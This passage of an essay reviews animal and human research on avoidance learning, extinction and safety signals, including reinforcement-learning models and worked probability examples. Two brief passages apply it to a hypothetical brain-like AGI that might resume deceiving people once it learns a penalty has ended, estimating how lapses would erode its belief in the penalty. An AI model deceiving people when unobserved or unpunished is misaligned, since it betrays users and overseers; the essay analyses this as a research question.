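Myers and colleagues first found settings that reproduced the behaviour of Sprague-Dawley rats, then changed three of them to model the Wistar-Kyoto strain. They reduced the tendency to try new actions, because the strain is inhibited, and the main effect was faster learning. They cut the critic's learning rate from 0.05 to 0.005, because the strain seems to have weaker dopamine function in the circuit that probably carries the error signal, and the main effect was slower extinction. They removed a tendency to repeat recent actions whatever their results, which they linked to working memory in the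 prefrontal cortex, and the main effect was the loss of warm-up.

The slow critic is the most instructive change, because persistence then comes from a fear that is slow to fade, whereas in the two-response example the habit survives without fear. In the model of Myers and colleagues, each press moves the preference for pressing part of the way towards the latest error instead of adding the error to it. If the error is 0, the preference fades, so pressing needs continuing relief. A critic that learns ten times more slowly takes longer to learn that the tone is harmless, and until then every press still brings relief. The two explanations differ because of one line in the actor's equation, and the rats' behaviour alone does not show which version is right.

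The model also addresses the possibility that Wistar-Kyoto rats simply feel shocks more keenly. Doubling the current does not make either strain learn much faster, but it makes Wistar-Kyoto rats even slower to stop. The simulation gave the same pattern when Myers and colleagues doubled the value of the shock. Most of this agreement is not an independent test, since they chose the three settings to reproduce differences they already knew about. Their one advance prediction was that the strains would still differ in the same ways if sessions came every 24 hours instead of every 48. An experiment with eight rats of each strain over 12 daily sessions confirmed it, but this is modest support because they predicted little change.

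### Avoidance as a pair of expectations

An actor-critic agent stores a value for the tone and a preference for jumping, and neither contains any information about shocks. People, by contrast, seem to know what their action prevents. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (2013) recounts an experiment that the behaviourist John Watson took over from Bekhterev. A person rests a hand on two electrodes, and a bell rings two seconds before a mild shock. Lifting a finger breaks the circuit and prevents the shock. The natural explanation is that the person lifts the finger because they expect a shock otherwise.

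Martin Seligman and James Johnston turned this natural explanation into a theory in 1973. They proposed that an animal that has learned to avoid expects no shock if it responds and a shock if it doesn't. It prefers no shock, so it responds. In their theory, fear of the tone comes from ordinary Pavlovian learning and can fade without affecting avoidance, because fear does not drive the response.

Expectations change when events contradict them. Every successful response confirms that responding brings no shock, and the animal never learns whether staying would bring one, because it never stays. Avoidance therefore persists, but it is also fragile, because a few trials without a response or a shock should be enough to overturn the expectation that keeps the animal jumping. After long training, the two-response model predicts that such trials teach nothing. Experiments that block the response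 can test these opposing predictions.

Unlike the actor-critic model, the theory does not specify how much a single shock changes an expectation, or what produces the first response before the animal has any expectation about it.

In the 2000s the psychologist Peter Lovibond gave expectations a larger role. He proposed that people learn to expect the unpleasant event after the signal, and also to expect that the response will prevent it. Expecting the event also makes a person anxious. Anxiety should therefore fall as soon as the person can respond, because the expected danger falls, and it should return if the response becomes unavailable, even after a long calm period. Seligman and Johnston had separated fear from avoidance, and Lovibond reconnected the two by making both depend on the same expectation. The model of Moutoussis and colleagues also implies that fear would return if the animal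 could not jump, because the animal would then enter the later states, which are still negative. The return of fear is therefore evidence against the simplest actor-critic model, but it does not distinguish the more elaborate versions from Lovibond's theory.

Expectation theories have a problem with lapses, which Moutoussis and colleagues express in terms of probability. Suppose an anxious person thinks there is a 20% chance that a situation is harmless, and that even a dangerous situation would pass without harm half the time. If she enters it once without protecting herself and nothing happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, raises the chance that it is harmless:

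0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

A second uneventful visit raises it to 0.5 and a third to 0.67. Avoidance reduces the number of such visits, so it can slow this correction a great deal. But visits on which she avoids are at worst uninformative, so avoidance cannot strengthen her belief in danger. Yet people's anxieties do grow, often while nothing bad happens to them, and the spontaneous decline of avoidance in the rodents doesn't seem to have a counterpart in psychiatric disorders.

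Moutoussis and colleagues suggest that some people take a harmless outcome for a narrow escape. A gambler who needs a six and rolls a five may feel that he nearly won, and such near-misses activate reward-related parts of the brain much as wins do. Similarly, when nobody mocks a woman with social anxiety in a coffee shop, she may conclude that she narrowly escaped being mocked. In the formula, this amounts to discounting the harmless explanation, in the extreme case to a probability of 0, which no amount of evidence can raise. They propose testing this hypothesis with experiments that present near-losses instead of near-wins. It might explain avoidance that grows, which neither the actor-critic models nor straightforward belief revision can explain.

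### Telling habits from expectations

Researchers in reinforcement learning draw the same contrast more generally. Model-free methods, such as the simple actor-critic, act on stored values and preferences, while model-based methods work out the best action from a representation of what leads to what. Moutoussis and colleagues give an example of the second kind from therapy. A patient they call Susie avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone there was very well dressed and would mock her looks. She stood outside one for an hour, unobserved, and recorded what people wore. Most dressed casually, and by her own account this alone gave her the courage to go in. She had not entered a coffee shop or felt any relief there, so a purely model-free learner would have had nothing to learn from. One patient's account is weak evidence about mechanisms, but other observations also suggest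 that avoidance is not purely model-free. People come to avoid things after seeing others show fear or being warned, as Krypotos and colleagues note, but stored preferences cannot change until the learner itself acts and experiences the consequences.

The cleanest test is to change how bad the unpleasant event is, away from the place where the animal avoids it. If the event becomes milder, an animal that acts on its expectations should adjust at once, while one that acts on stored preferences should carry on until it has relearned them. Lloyd and Dayan describe a study by Fernando and colleagues in which rats received shocks together with morphine or amphetamine, which dull pain. Afterwards the rats pressed a lever less to avoid shock. Similar studies have found the same sensitivity in people. Lloyd and Dayan cautiously conclude that model-based learning influences avoidance under at least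 some conditions.

*Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* (2018) found evidence of both kinds of control in experiments on avoiding pain, and the balance between them depended on how reliable each system was. Control passed between the systems more readily in avoidance than in learning about rewards. The long argument between reinforcement theorists and expectation theorists may therefore have been partly about two systems that operate in the same animal, with different experiments bringing out one or the other.

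For a brain-like AGI, the difference would matter when circumstances changed. A habit of not deceiving people could continue even if the AGI found out that the penalty had ended, whereas an AGI that refrained only because it expected the penalty could lose its reason at once. A capable planner would presumably have both systems, as animals seem to, and habits alone would not determine what it did in a new situation.

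### What dopamine does when an animal avoids

If the brain runs something like an actor-critic algorithm, dopamine should fall when a warning signal predicts an unavoidable shock and rise when the animal escapes a danger it expected. Oleson and colleagues measured dopamine in rats in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region in the lower part of the striatum that many researchers identify with the critic. The warning signal lowered dopamine when the rats could not avoid the shock. When they could avoid it, the signal raised dopamine on trials where they went on to do so and lowered it on trials where they failed.

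The model predicts the falls in dopamine. The rises are harder to explain, because the tone's value never climbs above 0 in the worked example, so the tone cannot produce a positive prediction error. Lloyd and Dayan propose that dopamine responds to improvement as well as to reward, so a signal that offers a chance of safety can count as positive. On this view, whether the animal believes it has any control should matter a great deal. In an experiment they cite, one animal of a pair had some control over the amount of shock through an escape response, and the other had none. After an hour of shocks, dopamine in the accumbens appeared to be raised in the animal with control and suppressed in its partner.

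We cannot tell from a recording whether the rise in dopamine teaches the response or helps to produce it, but drugs separate these possibilities to some degree. Rats whose D2 receptors (one of the main types of dopamine receptor) are blocked can still learn to fear a signal but are worse at learning the response that would avoid the shock. This looks like damage to the actor with the critic left intact. After training, however, blocking the same receptors in the shell of the accumbens fairly quickly suppresses an avoidance response that the rat has already learned, which suggests that dopamine also affects whether the animal carries out what it has learned.

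Lloyd and Dayan think that actor-critic accounts ignore the innate defensive reactions that Bolles emphasised and have not fully incorporated control. *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2019) includes these reactions in a model of the behaviour and dopamine signals that Gentry and colleagues had recorded in rats avoiding shock. Instrumental learning alone accounted for the rats that avoided well, but to explain the poor avoiders they needed to add what they call Pavlovian misbehaviour, in which an automatic reaction to threat interferes with the response that would prevent the shock.

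Automatic withdrawal can also keep a learner safe while it explores. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) presents a model in which a Pavlovian fear system learns only about punishments and pushes towards withdrawal, while an instrumental system learns about rewards and punishments together. A weight sets how much each system contributes to the decision. In the flexible version of the model, this weight depends on a running average of the size of recent prediction errors, so the influence of fear changes as the learner gets better at predicting outcomes.

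## Why successful avoidance resists extinction

Most learned reactions fade quickly once the expected event stops occurring. A dog that salivates at a signal for food stops within several trials, and a dog that bends its leg at a signal for an unavoidable shock stops within a few sessions. Avoidance can last far longer. Animals trained with a strong shock a few seconds after the signal kept avoiding through months of experiments, according to *Mechanisms of Motivation in Avoidance Behavior* (Wyrwicka, 1980).

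### The dogs that kept jumping

The best-known case is an experiment that Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published in 1953. They trained dogs in the two-compartment box with a shock just below the strength that makes muscles lock. As a warning, the lighting changed and a gate above the barrier rose, and a dog then had ten seconds to jump. Once the dogs were jumping reliably, the experimenters disconnected the current but kept giving the signal for 200 trials. None of the dogs stopped jumping, and they tended to jump sooner at the end of those trials than at the beginning.

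The experimenters then tried harder to stop the jumping by electrifying the side where the dogs landed, but most dogs kept jumping into the shock. They also blocked the way with a sheet of glass, so that a dog had to stay where it was and could find out that nothing happened. The dogs stopped trying to jump while the glass was there, but Wyrwicka reports that this did not last once the glass was removed.

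Krypotos and colleagues treat the experiment as early evidence against Mowrer. They reason that repeated signals without shock normally extinguish fear, so dogs that kept jumping must have had some other reason. This assumes that the dogs' fear did extinguish. In an ordinary extinction experiment the animal has to sit through the whole signal, whereas these dogs escaped it within seconds. Solomon and Wynne thought the fear remained, and they based their explanation on that.

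### Anxiety conservation and partial irreversibility

Solomon and Wynne kept Mowrer's two factors and in 1954 added two principles to explain why the dogs kept jumping. They called the first anxiety conservation. Fear takes a little time to develop after the signal starts, so a dog that jumps at once crosses before it becomes afraid. They assumed that fear can extinguish only if the animal feels it and no shock follows, so the signal can still frighten a dog that always jumps quickly. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had a related idea, that the response prevents the animal from connecting the signal with the relief that follows.

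In the 1954 theory, a slow jump keeps the habit going because fear has time to build up, and the relief from jumping then strengthens the habit. In the model of Moutoussis and colleagues, late jumps instead weaken the habit and eventually end it. Both effects could occur in one animal. Which is stronger would depend on how fast the fear fades compared with how much each bout of relief adds to the habit, and the 1954 theory doesn't specify either quantity.

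The other principle, partial irreversibility, is that very intense fear conditioning never wears off completely. Solomon and Wynne took this from W. Horsley Gantt, who had found that dogs' hearts still reacted to a signal for shock months and even years after the last shock. Later recordings by Soltysik and Kowalska point the same way. A dog's heart sped up at a sound that had once come before shock, but hardly at all at new sounds. It slowed as soon as the dog made its avoidance response and the sound stopped, then sped up again at the next sound.

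The heart recordings support irreversibility better than they support conservation. If a quick response spared the dog its fear, its heart should not have reacted. Instead, it kept reacting through trial after trial without shock. A trace of this kind need not produce any avoidance, however. When Halas and Beardsley recorded from nerve cells in the first relay of the hearing pathway in cats, the cells still responded to the warning signal after the cats had stopped avoiding.

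Wyrwicka objects that some dogs stop very quickly. In experiments by Bregadze and by Elżbieta Fonberg, the signal did not end when the dog responded. Fonberg kept it going until the dog had let ten seconds pass without another response, and her dogs stopped avoiding after four sessions, 46 trials in all. Wyrwicka argues that such a small change in procedure should not have had such a large effect if intense fear were conserved and irreversible. She proposes that the animal responds because responding improves how it feels. The signal revives the unpleasant memory of the shock, and the response ends both the signal and the memory. Each signal without a shock then strengthens avoidance, because the animal feels better every time it responds. Once the response no longer ends the signal, it brings no improvement and dies out, as a response for food does when the food stops.

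Fonberg's procedure changed several things at once, though. Her dogs got no relief from responding, but ten seconds without a response ended the signal, so they did get relief from not responding. They also heard the signal without shock for much longer than a fast jumper ever does, which is the exposure that Solomon and Wynne thought a dog needs for its fear to extinguish. Fonberg's result is therefore compatible with anxiety conservation. It is harder to reconcile with irreversibility, unless that principle is read as a claim about traces in the heart and nervous system and not as a claim that the behaviour is permanent.

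### Measuring the fear

In 1963, Kamin, Brimer and Black set out to measure how afraid a practised avoider is, using a method that did not depend on the avoidance response. A hungry rat presses a lever for food less often when it hears something frightening, so the drop in pressing measures fear. They first taught rats to press for food, then trained them to avoid shock in a two-compartment box, stopping each group after 1, 3, 9 or 27 avoidances in a row. Finally, they sounded the warning signal while the rats were back at the lever.

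The signal disrupted pressing more in rats that had reached nine avoidances than in rats that had reached one, three or 27. So the best avoiders were less afraid of the signal than the moderately good ones.

This counts against the view that fear sustains the response, since the response should then weaken along with the fear. It also counts against the strict form of anxiety conservation, because successful avoidance had not fully preserved the fear. The pattern resembles the fall and recovery of the tone's value in the actor-critic model.

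Mowrer's theory can still be defended. The rats with 27 avoidances were less afraid but not necessarily unafraid, and a well-practised response may need very little fear to trigger it. Kamin, Brimer and Black's rats had also seen only a few dozen trials, while Solomon's dogs went through hundreds after a near-paralysing shock. An experiment would have to measure fear at the two-hundredth trial to determine whether those dogs were jumping out of fear or habit.

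### What an avoider never finds out

One explanation of persistence does not need any special property of fear. An animal that always jumps never finds out that the current is off. Psychologists call this protection from extinction. Thurston and Cassaday (2022) note in *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* that safety signals can protect fear from extinction in a similar way.

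A small calculation makes the effect exact. Suppose a dog has some belief about the probability that it will be shocked if it stays. A convenient way to write such a belief is a Beta distribution, which for this purpose is just two counts, one for the times that staying brought a shock and one for the times that it did not. The dog's best estimate is the first count divided by the sum of both. A dog with the belief Beta(9, 1) has in effect seen nine shocks and one lucky escape, and its estimate is:

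9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

Now the experimenter disconnects the current and the dog jumps successfully 200 times. It never stays, so neither count changes, and its estimate after 200 safe trials is still 0.9. Then the experimenter blocks the jump ten times, and each time nothing happens. The second count rises from 1 to 11:

9 / (9 + 11) = 0.45

Ten blocked trials halved the dog's estimated probability of shock, which 200 successful trials had left unchanged. Whether the dog now stops jumping depends on how much it minds the effort. Jumping is worthwhile as long as the estimated probability of shock, multiplied by how bad the shock is, exceeds how bad the effort is. If the effort is a tenth as bad as a shock, the dog should keep jumping until the estimate falls to 0.1, which takes 80 blocked trials. If it is half as bad, eight are enough. An animal can therefore keep making a low-effort response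 despite a great deal of evidence that no shock is coming, without being irrational or acting out of habit.

How firmly the dog holds its belief also matters. A dog with Beta(90, 10) has the same estimate of 0.9, but ten blocked trials lower it only to 90/110, or about 0.82.

The protection is also complete only if the learner never fails to avoid. The trained dog in the two-response model stayed put on about one trial in twenty. If a real dog did that, 200 trials without current would include about ten on which it stayed and saw that nothing happened, and its estimate would fall to 0.45 without the experimenter intervening. On this account, even occasional failures should slowly extinguish avoidance. Solomon's dogs were unusual in how rarely they stayed, so they had few chances to learn that the current was off.

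### Buttons and safety behaviours

Clinicians worry about protection from extinction because anxious people take small precautions, called safety behaviours, such as sitting by the exit or carrying pills they never use. Someone who has sat by the exit on a hundred bus journeys may believe that the seat kept them safe every time.

Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues tested this idea in *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs* (2009). They paired neutral stimuli with electric shocks and taught participants to press a button that prevented the shock. They then repeatedly showed one of the feared stimuli without shock, and let only one group press the button. When the button was later unavailable to everyone, that group still expected a shock and reacted to the stimulus more strongly than the other group, because it had learned little from the same harmless trials.

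Whether a precaution has this effect seems to depend on how thorough it is. In *Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?*, participants went through extinction with a behaviour that ruled out the threat, one that only reduced it, or none. The behaviour that ruled out the threat prevented extinction learning in both experiments, as one would expect if people learn by reasoning about evidence. If a precaution makes shock impossible, a trial without shock is equally likely whether the stimulus is dangerous or harmless, so the learner can't tell which it is. If the precaution only makes shock less likely, a trial without shock is some evidence that the stimulus is harmless. For example, if someone starts with odds of nine to one that a stimulus is dangerous, and thinks a dangerous one would still give her a 45% chance of shock despite her precaution, each trial without shock multiplies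 those odds by 0.55. After four such trials, she should think the stimulus is more likely harmless than not.

Avoidance can persist even after the precaution is taken away and the fear is extinguished, as Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) found in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*. Their participants learned to click a button during a danger signal to cancel a shock. The experimenters then prevented clicking, by removing the button in one experiment and by telling people not to click in the other, and presented the signal without shocks. Avoidance returned when they made the button available again.

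In the second experiment, according to the corrected results in the *Corrigendum* (2021), participants had two trials of conditioning, eight with the button, eight without it (twelve for one group), four with the button again and four more without it. Throughout, they rated the signal on a scale of 0 (safe), 1 (uncertain) and 2 (danger). Fear declined while people were clicking successfully, rose sharply when they could no longer click, and then extinguished as no shocks came. When the button returned, many people clicked it again, although their fear stayed low. When they lost the button once more, their ratings of danger went back up.

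Lovibond's theory predicts the jump in fear when the button disappeared, which the simplest actor-critic model cannot explain. The return of clicking could be a habit or a reasonable precaution, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Clicking had almost no downside for these participants, and someone who starts from Beta(9, 1) would still put the risk at 0.5 after eight harmless trials, so she would have good reason to click. The later rise in danger ratings suggests that for some people the clicking itself revived the idea that there was something to guard against.

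### Blocking the response

Response prevention forces the learner to stay and find out what happens without the avoidance response. It is a standard part of treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and it also distinguishes two accounts of avoidance. Seligman and Johnston's theory predicts that a few blocked trials should end avoidance, while the two-response actor-critic model predicts that they should teach a well-trained animal nothing.

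Animal experiments have mostly supported Seligman and Johnston, with large exceptions. In 1966 Morrie Baum kept animals for a few minutes, without shock, on the grid floor where they had earlier been shocked, and the avoidance response extinguished rapidly. Prado-Alcalá later found that this method did not always work unless he also electrically stimulated the brain to produce behaviour incompatible with avoiding.

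Solomon's glass barrier failed in a different way, because the dogs evidently learned something but did not apply it. The Beta calculation assumed that a dog counts a blocked trial as evidence about staying in general, but a dog might instead conclude that nothing happens *when the glass is there*. The ten quiet trials would then go into a separate pair of counts, and the dog's belief about staying when the way is open would remain at 0.9. There is good evidence that extinction depends on circumstances in this way, since an extinguished fear often returns when the animal or person meets the signal in a different place or at a later time. Removing the button in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiment may have had the same effect as the glass.

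Long practice makes response prevention less effective, at least in rats. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats given 8 or 20 days of avoidance training, in which they could escape a shock from the floor by stepping onto a small platform. For the next four days, the experimenters sounded the warning tone without shocks while a sheet of Plexiglas kept the rats off the platform. Both groups froze equally at first, but by the end the rats with 20 days of training froze much more than the others, and they kept avoiding afterwards.

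A firmer belief about the tone could explain why rats with more training started with the same fear as the others but corrected it more slowly, just as Beta(90, 10) has the same mean as Beta(9, 1) but shifts less with each new observation. But the overtrained rats also pressed less for food before the tone came on, when they had nothing in particular to fear, so a belief about the tone can't be the full explanation. The study's explanation is that being cut off from the platform made them generally anxious.

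### When avoidance does extinguish

Avoidance almost never went away by itself in Solomon's dogs, but it did in many other experiments. Wyrwicka's survey includes cases in which the shock was weak, the interval between signal and shock was long, and the animals stopped avoiding after several signals without shock.

Rats that press a lever to avoid shock also usually stop. In *Altered activity of the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala*, rats learned to avoid over ten sessions, then avoided less and less over six extinction sessions. *Effects of Psychotropic Agents on Extinction of Lever-Press Avoidance* used the two strains that Myers and colleagues modelled. Both strains avoided less as extinction went on, the Wistar-Kyoto rats again more slowly. The antidepressant desipramine sped up extinction in the Wistar-Kyoto rats but made the ordinary Sprague-Dawley rats avoid more. These opposite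 effects suggest that the two strains may persist for different reasons, so a single explanation of persistence may not cover even one species of rat.

Avoidance can decline very quickly. In *Persistent active avoidance correlates with activity in prelimbic cortex and ventral striatum*, rats had ten days of training with a platform, then two days with 15 tones a day and no shock. On the first of those two days, the share of the tone that the rats spent on the platform fell from 66% to 10%. It was 27% at the start of the next day and 24% in a test the day after that. The rats could use the platform on every trial, but protection from extinction did not preserve their avoidance.

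The rats varied a good deal around the average. Seven of them, 30% of the group, still spent more than 40% of the time on the platform in the final test. These were not clearly the most frightened rats, since the correlation between avoidance and freezing was weak (0.29) and could have been due to chance. With so few animals, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link, so it shows only that fear and avoidance were not strongly linked in these rats, not that they were separate.

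The platform probably differs from Solomon's barrier because a rat on it cannot reach the lever that gives it food, so it gives up food for safety at every tone. In the Beta calculation, the more food the rat gives up, the sooner it should leave, and each time it leaves it learns more. López-Moraga, Luyten and Beckers (2024), in *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats*, found that having been able to avoid during training made no significant difference to how well the rats' fear of the tone extinguished, whether or not the platform was available during extinction. They suggest that avoidance does not do the harm seen in other studies when it requires a realistic sacrifice. This is an inference from the kind of task, because the study compared rats with different histories of avoidance and did not vary the sacrifice. Still, it fits the contrast with the human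 experiments, where pressing the button required no sacrifice.

A human study with a costly response is harder to interpret. Participants in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior* could choose how much to avoid, not just whether to avoid, and the groups did not differ as expected in protection from extinction. The study offers two explanations. People who still partly avoided during extinction could have credited their own precaution for the missing shock, and so learned less from its absence. The change of circumstances between the extinction phase and the test could also have brought fear back. Either would hide a real effect, so the result is weak evidence that costly avoidance leaves extinction unharmed.

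Some of the disagreement disappears once we separate animals that keep both fear and avoidance from those that keep only avoidance. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* counts avoidance as extinction-resistant if it continues after the animal has had repeated signals without shock. The review notes that in some animals fear and avoidance both persist, most often when the animal could avoid during extinction and so had few chances to learn that the signal was harmless. In others the fear is gone but the avoidance continues, perhaps as a habit with its own brain circuits. Response prevention should help the first group a great deal, but it might do little for the second, which may already know that the signal is harmless. The review adds that the distinction matters for patients, because those who keep avoiding after exposure therapy may be more likely to relapse.

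The claim that avoidance persists is therefore strong only under particular conditions. The dogs in the 1953 experiments had a violent shock, a short and clear signal and an easy response, and they almost never failed to respond. When any of these conditions changes, avoidance often fades within days, though a minority of animals keep avoiding. I would not treat the dogs as the normal case, and nobody has shown that avoidance is strictly permanent in any species.

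A hypothetical brain-like AGI would also have many more opportunities to lapse than the dogs did. Suppose it began with a Beta(9, 1) belief that deceiving someone brings a penalty, and the penalty then stopped working. If it deceived someone once in a thousand opportunities, it would most likely get through 200 opportunities without a lapse, and its estimate of the chance of a penalty would stay at 0.9. Over 100,000 opportunities it would lapse about a hundred times, and its estimate would fall to 9/110, or about 0.08.

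## Safety signals and relief

When a rat presses a lever to avoid a shock, it feels the lever move and hears it click. Both sensations regularly come before a period without shocks, so they can become safety signals, which are stimuli that predict the absence of an otherwise expected unpleasant event. If safety signals are rewarding, the rat gets a reward each time it presses, so the absence of a shock doesn't have to be the reward.

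### What makes a signal safe

A safety signal predicts the absence of something bad that is otherwise expected, unlike a stimulus that merely has no consequences. For example, a light is a safety signal if shocks are less likely when it is on than when it is off. A light that comes on independently of the shocks is not a safety signal, and neither is a light in a box where nothing bad ever happens.

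In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a version of the learning rule that makes this difference exact. They assumed that an animal's expectation is the sum of the values of all the stimuli present, and that each of those stimuli learns from the shared error:

*V*(stimulus) ← *V*(stimulus) + *α* × (*r* − sum of the values of all stimuli present)

Suppose a tone has come before shock so often that its value is −1. The experimenter then adds a light on some trials and gives no shock on those trials. On the first such trial, the animal expects −1 and gets 0, so the error is +1. If *α* is 0.2, the light's value rises from 0 to +0.2. The tone's value also rises, to −0.8, but further shocks on the trials without the light push it down again. Learning ends with the tone at −1 and the light at +1, which add up to the correct prediction of 0. If the experimenter instead shows the light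 by itself without a shock, the animal expects 0 and gets 0, so the light's value stays at 0. The light therefore becomes a safety signal only when it accompanies the tone, even though no shock follows it in either case.

A safety signal often produces no visible reaction by itself, so experimenters use two tests to detect its effects. In the summation test, they present it together with a warning signal that it has never accompanied. The safety signal should reduce the animal's fear, because −1 and +1 add up to 0. In the retardation test, they start giving a shock after the safety signal. The signal should be slow to become a warning signal, because its value has further to fall. In the example, the value of a neutral stimulus falls below −0.5 after four shocks, whereas the light's value takes seven.

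A stimulus might reduce fear only because it distracts the animal, or be slow to become a warning signal only because the animal has learned to ignore it. But a distracting stimulus should become a warning signal quickly, and one that the animal ignores should not reduce fear, so Rescorla proposed in 1969 that a stimulus should have to pass tests for both effects to count as a safety signal. Thurston and Cassaday note that researchers widely use both tests with animals, but that few human studies have confirmed a safety signal even by the summation test, which checks whether the stimulus reduces fear.

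Experimenters have found it very hard to make a safety signal lose its value by repeatedly presenting it by itself. The rule wrongly predicts that this will work, on the grounds that the animal expects something good and gets nothing.

Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo showed in 1965 that a safety signal can reduce avoidance. They trained dogs to postpone shocks by jumping a barrier, using Sidman's schedule, which has no warning signal. Separately, they confined the dogs to one side of the box and taught them that one tone came before shock and another meant that no shock would come. When they later played the tones during avoidance, the dogs jumped more during the warning tone and less during the safety tone. The dogs had not learned to jump in response to either tone, so the tones probably acted by raising and lowering the fear that drove the jumping.

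### A reward at the moment of the response

Konorski had already given safety a central part in avoidance. Fernando, Urcelay and colleagues (2014), in *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, trace the idea to experiments that Konorski and Stefan Miller did in the 1930s, in which an avoidance response suppressed the animal's defensive reaction to the warning signal. Konorski reasoned that an animal comes to fear the place where it gets shocks, along with any warning signal. Because its response prevents the shock, the sensations the response produces come to predict that no shock will follow. These sensations become safety signals, which reinforce the response by inhibiting fear.

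In safety-signal theory, as in Mowrer's, relief reinforces avoidance, but the relief comes from the arrival of a safety signal and does not require a warning signal to end. The theory can therefore explain why animals learn to avoid when the warning signal continues after the response, and why they learn on Sidman's schedule. It also includes a reward that closely follows the response, as behaviourists required.

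To explain why a safety signal should feel good, later theorists proposed two motivational systems, one for good things and one for bad, each of which inhibits the other. Fear suppresses the system for good things, and when a safety signal reduces the fear, that system rebounds. On this account, a safety signal is rewarding only to an animal that is already afraid. Thurston and Cassaday describe rats that took more deep breaths, resembling sighs of relief, when they got a signal that an expected shock would not come.

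The best evidence that safety signals reinforce avoidance comes from a 1969 experiment by Weisman and Litner, described in *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024). Rats learned to turn a wheel to avoid shocks. In separate sessions, one group heard a tone that never came with shock, and a control group got tones and shocks at random. When the experimenters then sounded the tone only for faster turning than usual, the first group sped up more than the controls. When they sounded it only for slower turning, the first group slowed down more than the controls. If the tone had simply calmed or excited the rats, it would not have both sped up and slowed down their turning.

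### Rats that press for a sound

Fernando and colleagues asked whether rats work for a safety signal out of habit or because they expect it. Their rats pressed a lever to avoid shocks that came without warning. Each press gave the rat a few seconds of safety, marked by a tone for half the rats and a hissing noise for the others.

They first had to show that the sound was a reward. They gave seven rats two levers that prevented shock equally well, but only one produced the sound. The rats tended to prefer that lever, and their preference followed the sound when the experimenters moved it to the other lever and back, although the preference was not statistically reliable while the sound was on the other lever. The preference also held in a session without shocks. When the experimenters later removed the sound, the rats made fewer avoidance presses but pressed more during the five safe seconds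 after each successful press, when pressing had no effect. So the sound reinforced avoidance presses but suppressed pressing while it played, much as the safety tone had suppressed jumping in Rescorla and LoLordo's dogs.

The experimenters tried to change the sound's value by playing it to rats under morphine, with no lever and no shocks. Other rats got the same amount of morphine and heard the same sounds, but never on the same day. In a later test without the drug, the rats that had heard the sound under morphine pressed the lever more to produce it. Amphetamine did not have this effect. Morphine may have made the sound pleasant in its own right without making it a better sign of safety, but the next step required only that the sound had gained value.

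In the final experiment, with 14 rats, presses produced no sound for the first ten minutes of the test. Some of the rats had already heard the sound under morphine, which had increased its value to them. If rats pressed because they expected the sound and wanted it, these rats should have pressed more than the others from the start. The two groups pressed at the same rate until presses produced the sound again, and then the rats that had heard it under morphine pressed more. Fernando and colleagues concluded that the sound had strengthened a habit of pressing without becoming a goal of the pressing.

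The groups later differed, which shows that the morphine treatment had changed the sound's value, so the equal rates in the first ten minutes were not simply due to a failed treatment. The group was small, however, and a modest difference could have gone undetected. The rats had also trained for about a month, and Fernando and colleagues suggest that rats with less practice might have adjusted their pressing to the sound's value.

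The same laboratory's study of shocks under morphine, described earlier, gave the opposite result, with rats pressing less even in a test without shocks. Together, the experiments suggest that a rat's avoidance reflects how bad it expects the shock to be, while the safety signal adds a habit that doesn't depend on the signal's current value. That habit could be one reason avoidance continues after the animal has stopped expecting shock.

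### Five experiments in people

People report relief when they avoid a shock. In studies that Fisher and Urcelay review, this relief was strongest early in training, as a prediction-error account implies. But these reports don't show that people will act to get relief.

Fisher and Urcelay therefore taught people to avoid an unpleasant picture, such as a spider or a dirty toilet, by pressing the space bar at the right moment. Striped patterns signalled when the picture was coming. For half of the participants, roughly vertical stripes came before the picture and roughly horizontal ones were harmless; the reverse was true for the other half. After each successful avoidance, a coloured shape appeared for three seconds as the safety signal.

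The test included no unpleasant pictures. Participants saw two new patterns with diagonal stripes, halfway between the dangerous and harmless patterns. Pressing during one of them produced the safety signal. Pressing during the other produced nothing or an unfamiliar shape, depending on the experiment. If the safety signal was a reward, participants should have pressed more during the pattern where pressing produced it.

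| What the other pattern produced | People analysed | Did people press more for the safety signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | Yes (*p* < 0.001) |
| The same shape in another colour | 55 | No (*p* = 0.96) |
| A different shape in another colour | 74 | Yes (*p* = 0.03) |
| Nothing (in the laboratory, with a loud tone instead of a picture) | 41 | Yes (*p* = 0.02) |
| A different shape in another colour (both patterns on screen, chosen by mouse click) | 54 | Unclear (*p* = 0.075 over all eight trials, 0.02 over the first four) |

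Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the signal had no effect.

The failure in the second experiment may only mean that a blue square and a green square looked like the same signal. Fisher and Urcelay cite pigeons that had learned to press a pedal to avoid shock, with a 1,000 Hz tone as the safety signal. The pigeons pressed less when the tone changed, and much less when it changed a lot. This explanation led to the third experiment, which used shapes that differed more. The effect appeared, but it was much smaller than in the first experiment. People may press partly because they like to see something happen on the screen, which an unfamiliar shape would satisfy as well as a safety signal does.

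The fifth experiment is weaker evidence than the others. Fisher and Urcelay preregistered its design, but they decided to analyse the first four trials separately only after noticing that people clicked less in the later ones. They found that people produced the safety signal 2.9 times on average and the unfamiliar shape 1.5 times. In all five experiments they excluded people who had never earned the signal in training, which removed 45 of the 100 who completed the second experiment. They report that including everyone gave the same results.

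When the safety signal appeared after a press, participants might also have inferred that the new pattern was one to avoid, because the signal used to mean that they had avoided the unpleasant picture. In the fifth experiment, people rated that picture as slightly more likely after the pattern that produced the safety signal (5.4 against 5.0 on a nine-point scale), but this difference could easily be chance. The experiments make it likely that safety signals reinforce avoidance in people, but the effect is modest and its explanation is not settled.

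### When a safety signal reduces avoidance

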